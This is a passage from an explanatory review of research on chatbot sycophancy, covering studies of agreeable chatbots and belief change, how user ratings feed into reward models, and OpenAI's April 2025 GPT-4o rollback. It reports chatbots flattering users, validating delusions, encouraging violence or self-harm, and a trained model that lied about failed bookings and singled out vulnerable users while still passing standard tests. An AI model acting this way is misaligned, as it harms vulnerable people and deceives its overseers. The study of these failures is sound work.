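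The second experiment switched to GPT-5 and to the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, with 1,019 participants. Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones made them less extreme and less certain. After a brief talk with an agreeable chatbot, people also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones very biased.

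In their third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues split the agreeable and disagreeable conditions. Some chatbots offered facts that supported or opposed the participant's view, while others validated or disagreed without giving facts. The researchers found that one-sided facts mainly caused the stronger attitudes, while validation mainly caused the enjoyment.

If the same is true of personal conflicts, the kind words in a reply may do less to strengthen the woman's beliefs than the case it makes against her sister. She could choose a reply because it is comforting and then be persuaded by its arguments. The experiments on personal conflicts fit this explanation. Cheng and colleagues found that how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends depended on whether the reply endorsed their behaviour. It made no significant difference whether the reply's tone was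 warm and informal or neutral and machine-like.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that Rathje and colleagues found an effect on attitudes only when models were told to be agreeable or disagreeable, and no effect from standard models without such instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite a study by Sun and Wang on self-driving cars, in which agreement without flattery increased people's trust in the AI but left their attitudes to the cars largely unchanged.

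### What happens compared with no chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the strongest evidence against the idea that agreeable chatbots generally push people further in the direction they already lean. They recruited 1,500 participants and gave each of them ten of 30 decision problems from economics and neighbouring fields, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with someone else.

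Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided without a chatbot, talked to an ordinary one, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The researchers measured polarisation in each group as

polarisation = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

Suppose that without a chatbot, people inclined to be generous give away £5 on average and people inclined to keep the money give £2. Polarisation is £3. If the averages after a chat are £4.50 and £2.50, polarisation has fallen to £2 because each side has moved towards the other.

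The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks. Yet it reduced polarisation by 0.22 standard deviations on average. The reduction was statistically significant in ten tasks, while polarisation rose significantly in only one. The effect did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral decisions, or between questions with a correct answer and matters of preference.

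Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this moderating effect. Even so, people who used the more sycophantic version ended up no more polarised than people who used no chatbot (p = 0.34). So sycophancy influenced choices, but in these tasks the useful content of the conversation roughly offset its effect. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers checked other explanations, such as extra time to think or people reacting against the chatbot, and found no evidence for them.

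Few experts had predicted this. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% expected the chatbot to increase polarisation.

People also became more confident that they had made the right decision for themselves, even though their choices had become more moderate on average. So if the woman feels surer after a chat, the chatbot may have repeated her opinion, or it may have raised a point that she had missed and then took into account.

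These findings don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues. Conlon and Schwardmann object that the earlier experiments compared sycophantic chatbots with chatbots built to disagree, which cannot show how either compares with having no chatbot. An agreeable chatbot could leave people surer of themselves than a critical one would, yet do no harm compared with thinking alone.

Personal quarrels may still be different. In an investment task, the model can explain a risk that the participant hasn't considered. In the dispute over the birthday dinner, almost all its information about the sister comes from the woman, so it has less to correct her with. She has also already walked out, so she has past behaviour to defend, unlike people doing the moral tasks in the experiment.

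The two teams also got different results on what users want. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people preferred the sycophantic replies. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were somewhat less interested in using it again. But the ordinary chatbot was already agreeable, so the results are compatible if people like a fair amount of agreement but dislike far more than that. Such people might regenerate both harsh replies and gushing ones.

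### Who chose the chatbot's manner

Being able to reject an answer doesn't necessarily protect a person from its influence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set to argue for one side. They could ignore its suggestions, but it still affected what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey. The assistant argued for its assigned side regardless of the user's view, so this was persuasion rather than sycophancy.

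*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) found that people using a conversational search tool asked more one-sided questions than people using ordinary web search, and that a chatbot that reinforced their views made this worse. People influenced the information they received through their questions, without rejecting any answers.

The table shows who decided how the chatbot behaved in each study, and what choice its users had.

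| Study | Who decided how the chatbot behaved | What people could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Researchers | Their own words in the live chat |
| Hall and Hart | Researchers; method of allocation unclear | The relationship problem and their own words |
| Rathje and colleagues | Researchers, when measuring attitudes | Which chatbot to talk to, when measuring preference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Researchers | Whether to use a chatbot for a later decision |
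| Jakesch and colleagues | Researchers | Whether to accept each suggestion |
| Sharma and colleagues | Researchers | What to ask |

None of these teams gave some people a regenerate button and withheld it from others. The closest evidence on choice comes from Rathje and colleagues, who found that people consistently chose agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones. That supports the idea that users would choose agreement if the options were labelled or familiar. But these people were choosing between two chatbots with fixed manners, while someone regenerating a reply is choosing between two answers from the same model.

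Conlon and Schwardmann also looked at when people wanted a chatbot's help. People sought it more for tasks where users, on average, found it more useful and more enjoyable, but not for tasks where it was more polarising. At least for these decisions, people didn't seem to be looking for confirmation that they were right.

### Conversations that last for months

Experiments usually end within an hour, but the most serious reported harms have been to people who talked to a chatbot for weeks or months. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. All the logs contained signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief in having discovered faster-than-light travel. One of the 19 died by suicide.

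The researchers wrote definitions for 28 kinds of message and used a language model to label the logs. The model's labels matched those of the majority of human annotators on about 78% of a test sample. The researchers identified delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages.

Sycophancy was common, but the paper is inconsistent about the rate, giving more than 70% of the chatbots' messages in one place and more than 80% in another. The category is broad enough to include summarising what a user has said to show understanding, which a good listener might also do. Such summaries accounted for 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. More worryingly, 37.5% of messages attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas. One chatbot told a user that a concept was the sort that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

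Some of these users worked hard to keep a chatbot as they liked it. One asked for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted the message into several conversations and kept revising it. Eventually the chatbot claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". This steering clearly reinforced a delusion, since the user supplied the text that produced the replies and then treated them as a discovery. The researchers' categories don't cover regenerating or editing, so the study doesn't show how often the 19 people used those controls.

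Conversations lasted more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, whether the message came from the user or the chatbot. Affection may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to express it. Moore and colleagues describe their results as correlations and say their sample is not representative. They also had no comparison group. Millions of people may receive similar flattery without developing delusions, and some of these 19 might have become ill without a chatbot.

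In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or by one of two kinds of voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to spend less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial can't show whether a month of validation makes someone more certain, because the researchers did not assign people to agreeable and critical chatbots or measure how strongly they held particular beliefs.

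### How repeated agreement could build certainty

Formal models offer an explanation of how small effects could accumulate. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes the simulation mentioned earlier, in which even idealised reasoners who update their beliefs perfectly can spiral into a false belief. A user shares a hunch, such as a secret pattern in stock prices, and the chatbot affirms it. The user becomes more confident and suggests a bolder version, which the chatbot also affirms.

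The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Each time the chatbot agrees with the woman, her odds of having been right change as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(agrees | she was right) / P(agrees | she was wrong)

Suppose a user is 50% sure she was right, and she thinks the chatbot is impartial, agreeing with people who are right 80% of the time and with people who are wrong 40% of the time. Each approval then doubles her odds of being right. After five approvals, the odds are 32 to 1 and she is 97% sure. If the chatbot would have agreed whatever she had done, the approvals gave her no information and she should still be 50% sure.

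Now suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that this chatbot agrees with everybody. Two approvals take her to 59%, but after five she is down to 57%. An impartial adviser would probably have disagreed by then, so the unbroken approval makes her suspect the chatbot more. Constant flattery is easier to detect than flattery mixed with honest answers, which helps explain why the simulated reasoners remained at risk even when they knew about sycophancy.

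Both calculations treat the approvals as separate pieces of evidence. In a real chat they usually aren't, because each reply stays in the context and makes similar replies more likely. Someone who counts them separately will become too confident even if the first answer was honest.

A chatbot can also mislead without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a user asking whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to affirm either suggestion. If it then supplies only examples that fit, the user gathers evidence without testing the idea.

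Peter Wason's 1960 reasoning task shows the same problem. The experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a rule, and participants try to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guess "even numbers going up by two" and test it with sets such as 8, 10, 12. The answer is yes every time, and they grow more confident, although the real rule is that the numbers increase. To find this out, they would have to try a set that breaks their rule, such as 1, 2, 3. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the *Rational Analysis* paper as evidence that using AI may strengthen this tendency.

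The woman faces a similar problem if she asks for signs that her sister is jealous. The chatbot might mention the sister's silence at dinner and her remark about money. A sister who was tired or short of cash might do the same, so these signs shouldn't make jealousy seem much more likely. The woman would learn more by asking what else could explain them.

### When validation helps

Validation can be useful, particularly for people in distress. Moore and colleagues note that patients can benefit from talking about suicidal thoughts and having someone acknowledge the pain behind them. An expert in TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* makes a similar point about painful experiences in general, but says validation becomes dangerous when it encourages harmful or risky behaviour.

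There is also experimental evidence that emotional support from a chatbot can help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder used a generative chatbot built for therapy. Their symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. But a therapy chatbot does much more than validate, so the trial doesn't show which part helped, and a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat.

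Therapy often includes some discomfort as well. In cognitive therapy, a patient learns to weigh the evidence for a distressing interpretation and look for one that fits better. A therapist may first say that it makes sense to feel abandoned after a sister refuses to pay, and then ask whether the refusal proves that she doesn't care. A chatbot that only validated the feeling, or that agreed that the sister doesn't care, would leave the interpretation unchanged.

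A chatbot can acknowledge a feeling without endorsing an action, and Moore and colleagues coded the two separately in logs from delusional spirals. After users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested other help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases.

The chatbots responded worse to thoughts of violence. They acknowledged the user's feelings in 59.6% of cases but discouraged violence in only 16.7%. The paper's introduction and a chart caption report that they encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, but a passage in the results gives 17%. By either figure, the chatbots sometimes went from sympathizing with the user to approving of an action. In one conversation, a user wanted to kill employees of a company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The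 chatbot told him to try to bring her back first and, if he still wanted revenge afterwards, to take it with her beside him.

Evidence that a chatbot can comfort someone in an ordinary quarrel without endorsing their side is more limited but encouraging. In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, tone had no significant effect on judgement, so a warm reply that criticised the user was about as effective as a cold one. Warmth also narrowed the gap in how much people trusted the integrity of approving and critical advisers, although this result was only just significant. A chatbot could therefore be kind to the woman and still advise her to apologise, without losing much of her trust or weakening the advice. However, the warm replies differed from the cold ones in informality and personal connection as well as emotion, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of acknowledging someone's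 feelings.

Replies that comfort without saying who was right are harder to judge. Since participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, the woman may take "it's painful to be left with the bill" as agreement that she was right to leave. To prevent that, the chatbot would have to add that it has heard only her side, or ask what her sister would say about the dinner.

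## Whether ratings and rejections make the model more agreeable for everyone

A company may use people's clicks to adjust the model that everybody talks to. If the woman and thousands of others give a thumbs-up to replies that take their side, the next version of the chatbot might take people's sides more often in its first answer.

### How a click could change the model

Developers train a language model to predict text, then adjust its behaviour in a second stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. The model first learns from examples of ideal answers, written by people or by other models. In the next step, reinforcement learning, it writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores combine several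 "reward signals", including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

To score how much people will like an answer, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model or preference model. In the standard method, people see two answers to the same message and pick one. If r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y in context x, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

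P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. Suppose answer A takes the woman's side, answer B suggests an apology, and both are equally well written. If 55 of 100 raters choose A, the reward model should score A higher than B by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

The raters were almost evenly split, but the trained model's answers may not be. Developers typically train the model to seek high scores while penalising it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result is

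new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(score difference / β)

Suppose the model originally gave answer A 30% of the time and B the rest. Training raises A's share to about 34% with β = 1, 76% with β = 0.1, and 96% with β = 0.05. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model if developers set β low enough and no other signal opposes it.

Ratings and retries don't fit this method neatly. A thumbs-up applies to one answer, so there is no pair to compare. A retry produces two answers, but the company has to guess which one the user preferred. ChatGPT used to ask users directly. In May 2023, according to *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024), it invited users who had regenerated an answer to say whether the new one was better, worse or the same, and each reply turned a retry into a pairwise comparison.

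### Whether people's choices reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed HH-RLHF, the crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic gathered for training. The researchers described how the answers in each pair differed using 23 features, then used logistic regression to find which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. But people also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal, so the data encouraged both truthfulness and agreement.

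Bhattacharjee and colleagues later separated deserved from undeserved agreement, which that analysis had not done. In HH-RLHF, people favoured the more validating answer by 15.1 percentage points when a user made a correct claim about their own actions or work, but by only 3.4 points when the user made a mistaken moral or personal claim.

The Chatbot Arena votes are more worrying, because voters there often favoured undeserved support on personal matters. Their preference for validating answers also rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, whereas in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 points to 2.9. Arena voters were judging answers to their own questions, which is closer to how people rate chatbots at home than the HH-RLHF crowdworkers' task of imagining themselves as the user.

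If most of the claims users make in the training data are true, a reward model can predict people's choices fairly well by giving agreement a high score, without checking the claim. A chatbot trained on those scores might then agree just as readily with false claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this as a possible implication, but their analysis of the three collections doesn't test it.

They did test one way sycophancy could arise without user feedback. Companies increasingly use language models as judges to score answers, and a judge told to reward empathy may give high scores to answers that take the user's side. The researchers chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to have this effect. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with judges that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement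 was 2.95 percentage points higher when the judges emphasised the values than when they suppressed them. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

The effect was modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Still, it means that users' clicks are only one possible reason a new version of a chatbot might be more flattering than the last.

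### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in which a company connected ratings with sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025. On Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every chat, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI said the update went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

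OpenAI published two explanations within days. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, it said that the update combined changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

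OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an undeserved approving answer 0.3 lower than an honest one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.2 higher. With equal weights, the approving answer scores 0.1 lower overall. If the developers halve the main signal's weight, it scores 0.05 higher. If the model initially gives the approving answer 30% of the time, training with β = 0.1 would reduce that to 14% with equal weights but raise it to 41% with the main signal's weight halved, even though users' ratings are the same in both cases.

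This is good evidence that ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, but it doesn't show how much they contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish results from versions trained without the thumbs signal. It also suspected that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

Training on user feedback does not always favour flattery. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI had earlier used ChatGPT users' reports of factual errors, along with other data, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely to invent facts than GPT-3.5. The company can use a thumbs-down for a wrong date to make the model more accurate, but a thumbs-down for unwelcome advice about a sister may make it less accurate.

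OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of the automated evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The automated results generally looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their response more weight than the testers' doubts.

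The trial on users had a deeper flaw, which was that it did not independently check the new reward signal. OpenAI says such trials measure thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and how much people use the model. If training has made a model better at winning thumbs-ups, a trial that counts them will usually show an improvement, whether the model has become more helpful or more flattering.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and to let some users try new versions early. In its first statement, the company promised to revise how it collected and used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily, but it did not say it would stop training on ratings.

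The same statement promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities and ways to give feedback that would affect their conversations immediately. User feedback had partly caused the problem, but choosing a personality has a different effect from rating an answer. If the woman chooses a warm personality, she changes only her own chats, whereas her thumbs-up may change everyone's if the company trains on it.

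### Training on approval alone

OpenAI had several reward signals, and at least one of them discouraged sycophancy. An experiment published the previous year suggests what can happen without such a check. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that had already had safety training, to earn good ratings from simulated users. They used KTO, a method that uses separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and doesn't need pairs of answers. After each round, the updated model held new conversations, received new ratings and was trained again.

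In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and gave good ratings if it encouraged them. The original model almost never did, but it learned to within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. In another setting, the model learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme. It also learned to claim that failed flight bookings had gone through, because users couldn't see the error and gave better ratings when they didn't hear about it.

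The researchers then made most of the therapy users reward sound advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from descriptions that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged them and behaved properly with the rest. Feedback could therefore make a model more agreeable mainly for the people most easily harmed by agreement, rather than for everyone, which is what critics of output controls fear.

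Harmful behaviour aimed only at vulnerable users would also be harder to detect. If a model encouraged harmful plans in every conversation with the vulnerable 2% and in none with anyone else, the overall rate would be only 2%. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than before training. Adding safety examples during training did little to reduce the manipulation but improved the test scores. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

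The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't show that any commercial chatbot has learned it. Language models played the users, and the researchers decided which users would reward harmful answers. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users behave that way, which is plausible. But companies train on many signals, and the model in this experiment was much weaker than current ones. A more capable model might be better at recognising vulnerable users, though its developers might also notice the manipulation more easily.

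### Retries as a signal in a companion app

Chai, the companion app discussed earlier, is the clearest public example of a company using the regenerate button to shape the replies other people see. Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a user would ask for a new reply. The app then used best-of-n selection to show the highest-scoring of four replies. The chatbot's own parameters didn't change, but earlier users' rejections helped determine which reply people saw first, even if those people had never pressed retry.

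The company tested this on groups of at least 10,000 new users each. After 30 days, retention (the share of users still using the app) was 24.7% higher in the group with the retry-based reward model than in a group without a reward model. A reward model trained to predict whether the conversation would continue raised retention by 12.1%, and one that combined both signals raised it by 30.3%. These increases are relative, so if 10 in 100 people would otherwise have stayed, a 24.7% increase means about 12 did.

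So people's rejections contain information that a company can use to keep other people talking. The researchers did not measure sycophancy, so it is unknown whether that information is a preference for agreement. Some of their results suggest that rejections partly reflect an answer's general quality. The reward model trained on retries reduced the retry rate by 7.9%, but the one trained only on continued conversations reduced it by 8.7%. If people mostly retried because of a distinct complaint, such as too much criticism, the model trained on retries should have been better at preventing them.

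Results from ratings on the same app were similar. Users gave the top score of four stars to 84.3% of the replies they rated. A reward model trained to avoid one-star replies made conversations 8.7% longer, while one trained to find four-star replies had no clear effect.

### How people rate conversations that may harm them

Anthropic's ratings come from a modern assistant and cover personal conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that they could leave people "disempowered". By this they mean that people come to believe something false, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a person's view of reality,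 most often because Claude validated doubtful beliefs. The rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

Some of these conversations resemble the woman's. Users repeatedly asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "did I handle it correctly". Claude called their partners toxic or told users to leave them, and users rarely objected.

The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, for all three kinds of distortion.

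The pattern changed when there were signs that harm had actually happened. People who had apparently acted on Claude's advice against their own values gave fewer thumbs-ups than average, and many expressed regret. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and later felt it wasn't really theirs. But people who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

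These results fit OpenAI's explanation that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. The woman might give a thumbs-up the evening the chatbot writes her a scathing message for her sister, then regret sending it once her sister has read it. Unless she comes back to change the rating, the company has only her approval on record. Collecting feedback later wouldn't help when a user never discovers the mistake.

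However, the ratings don't prove that people prefer harmful answers. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a franker reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Disempowerment is also broader than sycophancy. It includes writing someone's messages for them, which they might like because it saves effort.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would give high scores to such answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used best-of-n selection to pick the replies the preference model scored highest. This was a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not change the rate of disempowering replies much.

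This gives some support to doubts about the feedback loop, because the preference model didn't show the strong preference for disempowering conversations that the raw ratings suggested. But it didn't correct the problem. The prompts were deliberately unrealistic, and the researchers warn that the system classified replies inconsistently.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose during 2025, and the cause is unclear. A feedback loop could explain the rise, but so could users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models might also make fewer basic errors for people to complain about, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of those rated. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. If that is right, any push towards agreement from users' ratings was too weak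 to outweigh the company's other training.

### Mixed motives and noisy feedback

Feedback can also fail to improve a model because companies can't easily tell what it means. Liu and colleagues studied complaints and praise in chat logs and tested how well GPT-4o-mini could find them. In fully labelled conversations, it found only 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback.

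They then tried using complaints to write better answers. A stronger model rewrote each criticised answer, either with the complaint or from the original question alone. When a reward model judged the two rewrites on the original question, the one that used the complaint won only 19% of the time. When the reward model was also given the complaint, the two did about equally well. Training on answers that used the complaints improved results on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex requests.

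Praise was unreliable too. In one of the two collections, much of the praise came from users who had got the chatbot to break its rules. This shows that praise can reward a model for giving in, although breaking rules on request is different from flattering a user about a quarrel.

Noisy ratings can still bias a model toward agreement. If people's reasons for rating were unrelated to agreement, their effects would cancel out, but even a slight preference for agreement becomes easier to learn with more data. With 400 comparisons, a 55% preference for agreement is about two standard errors from an even split. Detecting a 51% preference with the same confidence takes about 10,000 comparisons, and a popular chatbot could collect far more than that.

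Some people reject flattery, and their feedback could protect users, but this depends on how the company counts rejections. Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 800 of 1,000 replies and criticises them in 200, and users reject 5% of the flattering replies and 10% of the critical ones. They will reject 40 flattering replies and 20 critical ones. Someone reading only the rejected replies would conclude that users dislike flattery more than criticism. A reward model compares rejected replies with accepted ones, so it would learn that users are twice as likely to reject criticism.

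The people who give feedback may not represent everyone else either. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 people, focusing on ChatGPT users who had submitted feedback. More than three quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63.1% were men. The researchers recruited people online, and their survey doesn't show who rates answers in general. They also argue that ChatGPT's design encouraged quick, individual feedback about performance and discouraged discussion of wider concerns. If most ratings are about performance, they may push the model towards accuracy more than towards agreement, although a user who dislikes a frank answer can easily call it unhelpful.

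### What companies say about training on feedback

By 2026, training involved much more than human ratings. Sharma and colleagues write that companies also generate training examples from written descriptions of how a model should behave, although human feedback remains central. The table shows that public evidence is stronger for some output controls than for others.

| Feedback | What the evidence documents | What remains presumed |
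|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT thumbs ratings | OpenAI used them as a reward signal in the April 2025 update | That they still influence how agreeable the model is |
| Claude thumbs ratings | A rating shares the whole conversation with Anthropic, which may train on it | That they have made any Claude model more agreeable |
| Regenerated ChatGPT answers | In May 2023, ChatGPT asked users to compare the old and new answers | That a retry without a rating affects training |
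| Chai retries | They trained a reward model that chose replies for other users | That the chosen replies were more agreeable |

The policies described earlier let OpenAI and Anthropic use rated conversations, but they don't show whether a particular rating reached a model or how much weight it had. In a 2026 account of a project that gave outside researchers access to usage data, Anthropic mentions consumers who had opted in to letting the company use their data to improve its models. This confirms that some users' conversations were available for that purpose in April and May 2026, but it doesn't show what the company did with their ratings or retries.

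Regenerated answers are the least certain case. OpenAI's two statements about GPT-4o discuss thumbs ratings and don't mention retries. A company could treat the reply a user kept as better than the one she replaced, and Chai's results suggest a commercial reason to try. If the woman regenerates the advice to apologise and continues from the reply that takes her side, that company would record that she preferred the second reply, whatever her reason for replacing the first.

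## How studies measure control, validation and belief change

A click on the regenerate button shows only that a user wanted another answer. Researchers need other measures, each of which can mislead, to learn why the user wanted it, whether they felt in control and how the new answer affected their beliefs.

### Whether people feel in control

The usual way to measure a sense of control is to ask. After each chat, Chien and colleagues had participants rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Three were about control:

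- "I feel in control of modifying the chatbot's responses."
- "The chatbot allows me to modify its responses."
- "I found it easy to modify the chatbot's response."

The first statement is about a feeling, and the second is about what the product permits. Someone can agree that a chatbot has an edit button and still feel that she has little say in the conversation. None of the statements covers whether changing a reply improved it. The woman who regenerates until the chatbot takes her side and someone who has just corrected her sister's name might both give all three a 5.

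People's choices can also conflict with their ratings of control. Participants in this pilot rated their ability to modify replies lower when they could overrule the filter. Yet after viewing a flagged reply, they chose to allow similar ones in future 68.3% of the time and refused 14.5% of the time, so they evidently wanted the option.

Researchers could compare felt control with actual control by giving people a goal, such as getting a franker reply, and counting how many succeed. If 70% succeed with a regenerate button and 60% without one, the button adds 10 percentage points of actual control, regardless of how much control people feel they have.

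### What logs record

Logs show what people did without relying on their memory. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people use a chatbot to recreate a picture, write to an employer and invent funny acronyms. For each task they logged 17 measures of behaviour, including backspaces, gaps between messages and how often someone edited a message after sending it. They also recorded how much those edits changed the text. Their list of measures doesn't include regenerating answers.

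A common measure of the size of an edit is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Dividing by the length of the longer text allows comparisons between long and short messages:

similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer text

Changing "I was wrong" to "I wasn't wrong" takes three insertions, which gives a similarity of 1 − 3/14, or 0.79, because the longer version has 14 characters. Those insertions reverse the meaning, but correcting the spelling of a long message might take 30 changes without affecting its meaning. Edit distance alone therefore can't distinguish a correction from a slanted retelling, so someone also has to read both versions.

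Morabito and colleagues used a similarity score of this kind to measure how closely people's finished work followed the chatbot's wording. In an emotional conversation, the same score could show how much of the woman's message to her sister came from the chatbot.

Their experiment also shows why a high number of retries is hard to interpret. On the acronym task, participants who had read an exaggerated description of their model sent more and shorter messages, with less time between them, than those whose description undersold it. The researchers think they were repeatedly asking for something the model couldn't do. People who regenerate a lot may likewise be expecting too much of the chatbot rather than looking for approval.

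A more useful log would keep every version of a reply, the time before each click, and the version the user continued from. Researchers could then label the replies and calculate

retry gap = P(retry | critical reply) − P(retry | approving reply)

If users regenerate 12% of critical replies and 4% of approving ones, the difference in regeneration rates is 8 percentage points. Because the first answer to a message is partly random, researchers could generate many answers to each message to estimate how likely a critical one was, then compare users who were about equally likely to get a critical answer but saw different ones. They would still have to account for other differences between the replies, since critical ones might also be longer or colder.

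### How researchers score answers

Measuring sycophancy in the answers themselves requires a rule for what counts as approval. Cheng and colleagues used an action endorsement rate:

action endorsement rate = explicit approvals / (explicit approvals + explicit disapprovals)

The language model GPT-4o classified each reply as explicit disapproval, explicit approval, implicit approval or neutral. A reply that answers the question without commenting on what the user did counts as implicit approval. The main figures leave out implicit approval and neutral replies.

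This exclusion removes most of the data. For the typical model, the rate on general advice questions was calculated from 885 of 3,027 replies, and the rate on harmful or dishonest acts from 1,432 of about 6,500. The exclusion can also make a model look more sycophantic without any increase in approval. Suppose a model approves of 180 actions in 1,000, disapproves of 120 and is noncommittal about the rest. Its rate is 180/300, or 60%. If it becomes noncommittal about half of the actions it used to disapprove of, the rate rises to 180/240, or 75%. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using all the replies. Nearly every model still endorsed users more than people did, although two fell below the human rate on advice questions when only explicit approval counted.

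The approval rate needs a human baseline because many actions deserve approval. On general advice questions, the human rate was 39%, based on professional columnists and popular Reddit replies. Cheng and colleagues report that the models' average was 48% higher, which would be about 58% if the increase is relative or 87% if it is in percentage points. A chart caption describing differences from the 39% baseline suggests that they mean percentage points.

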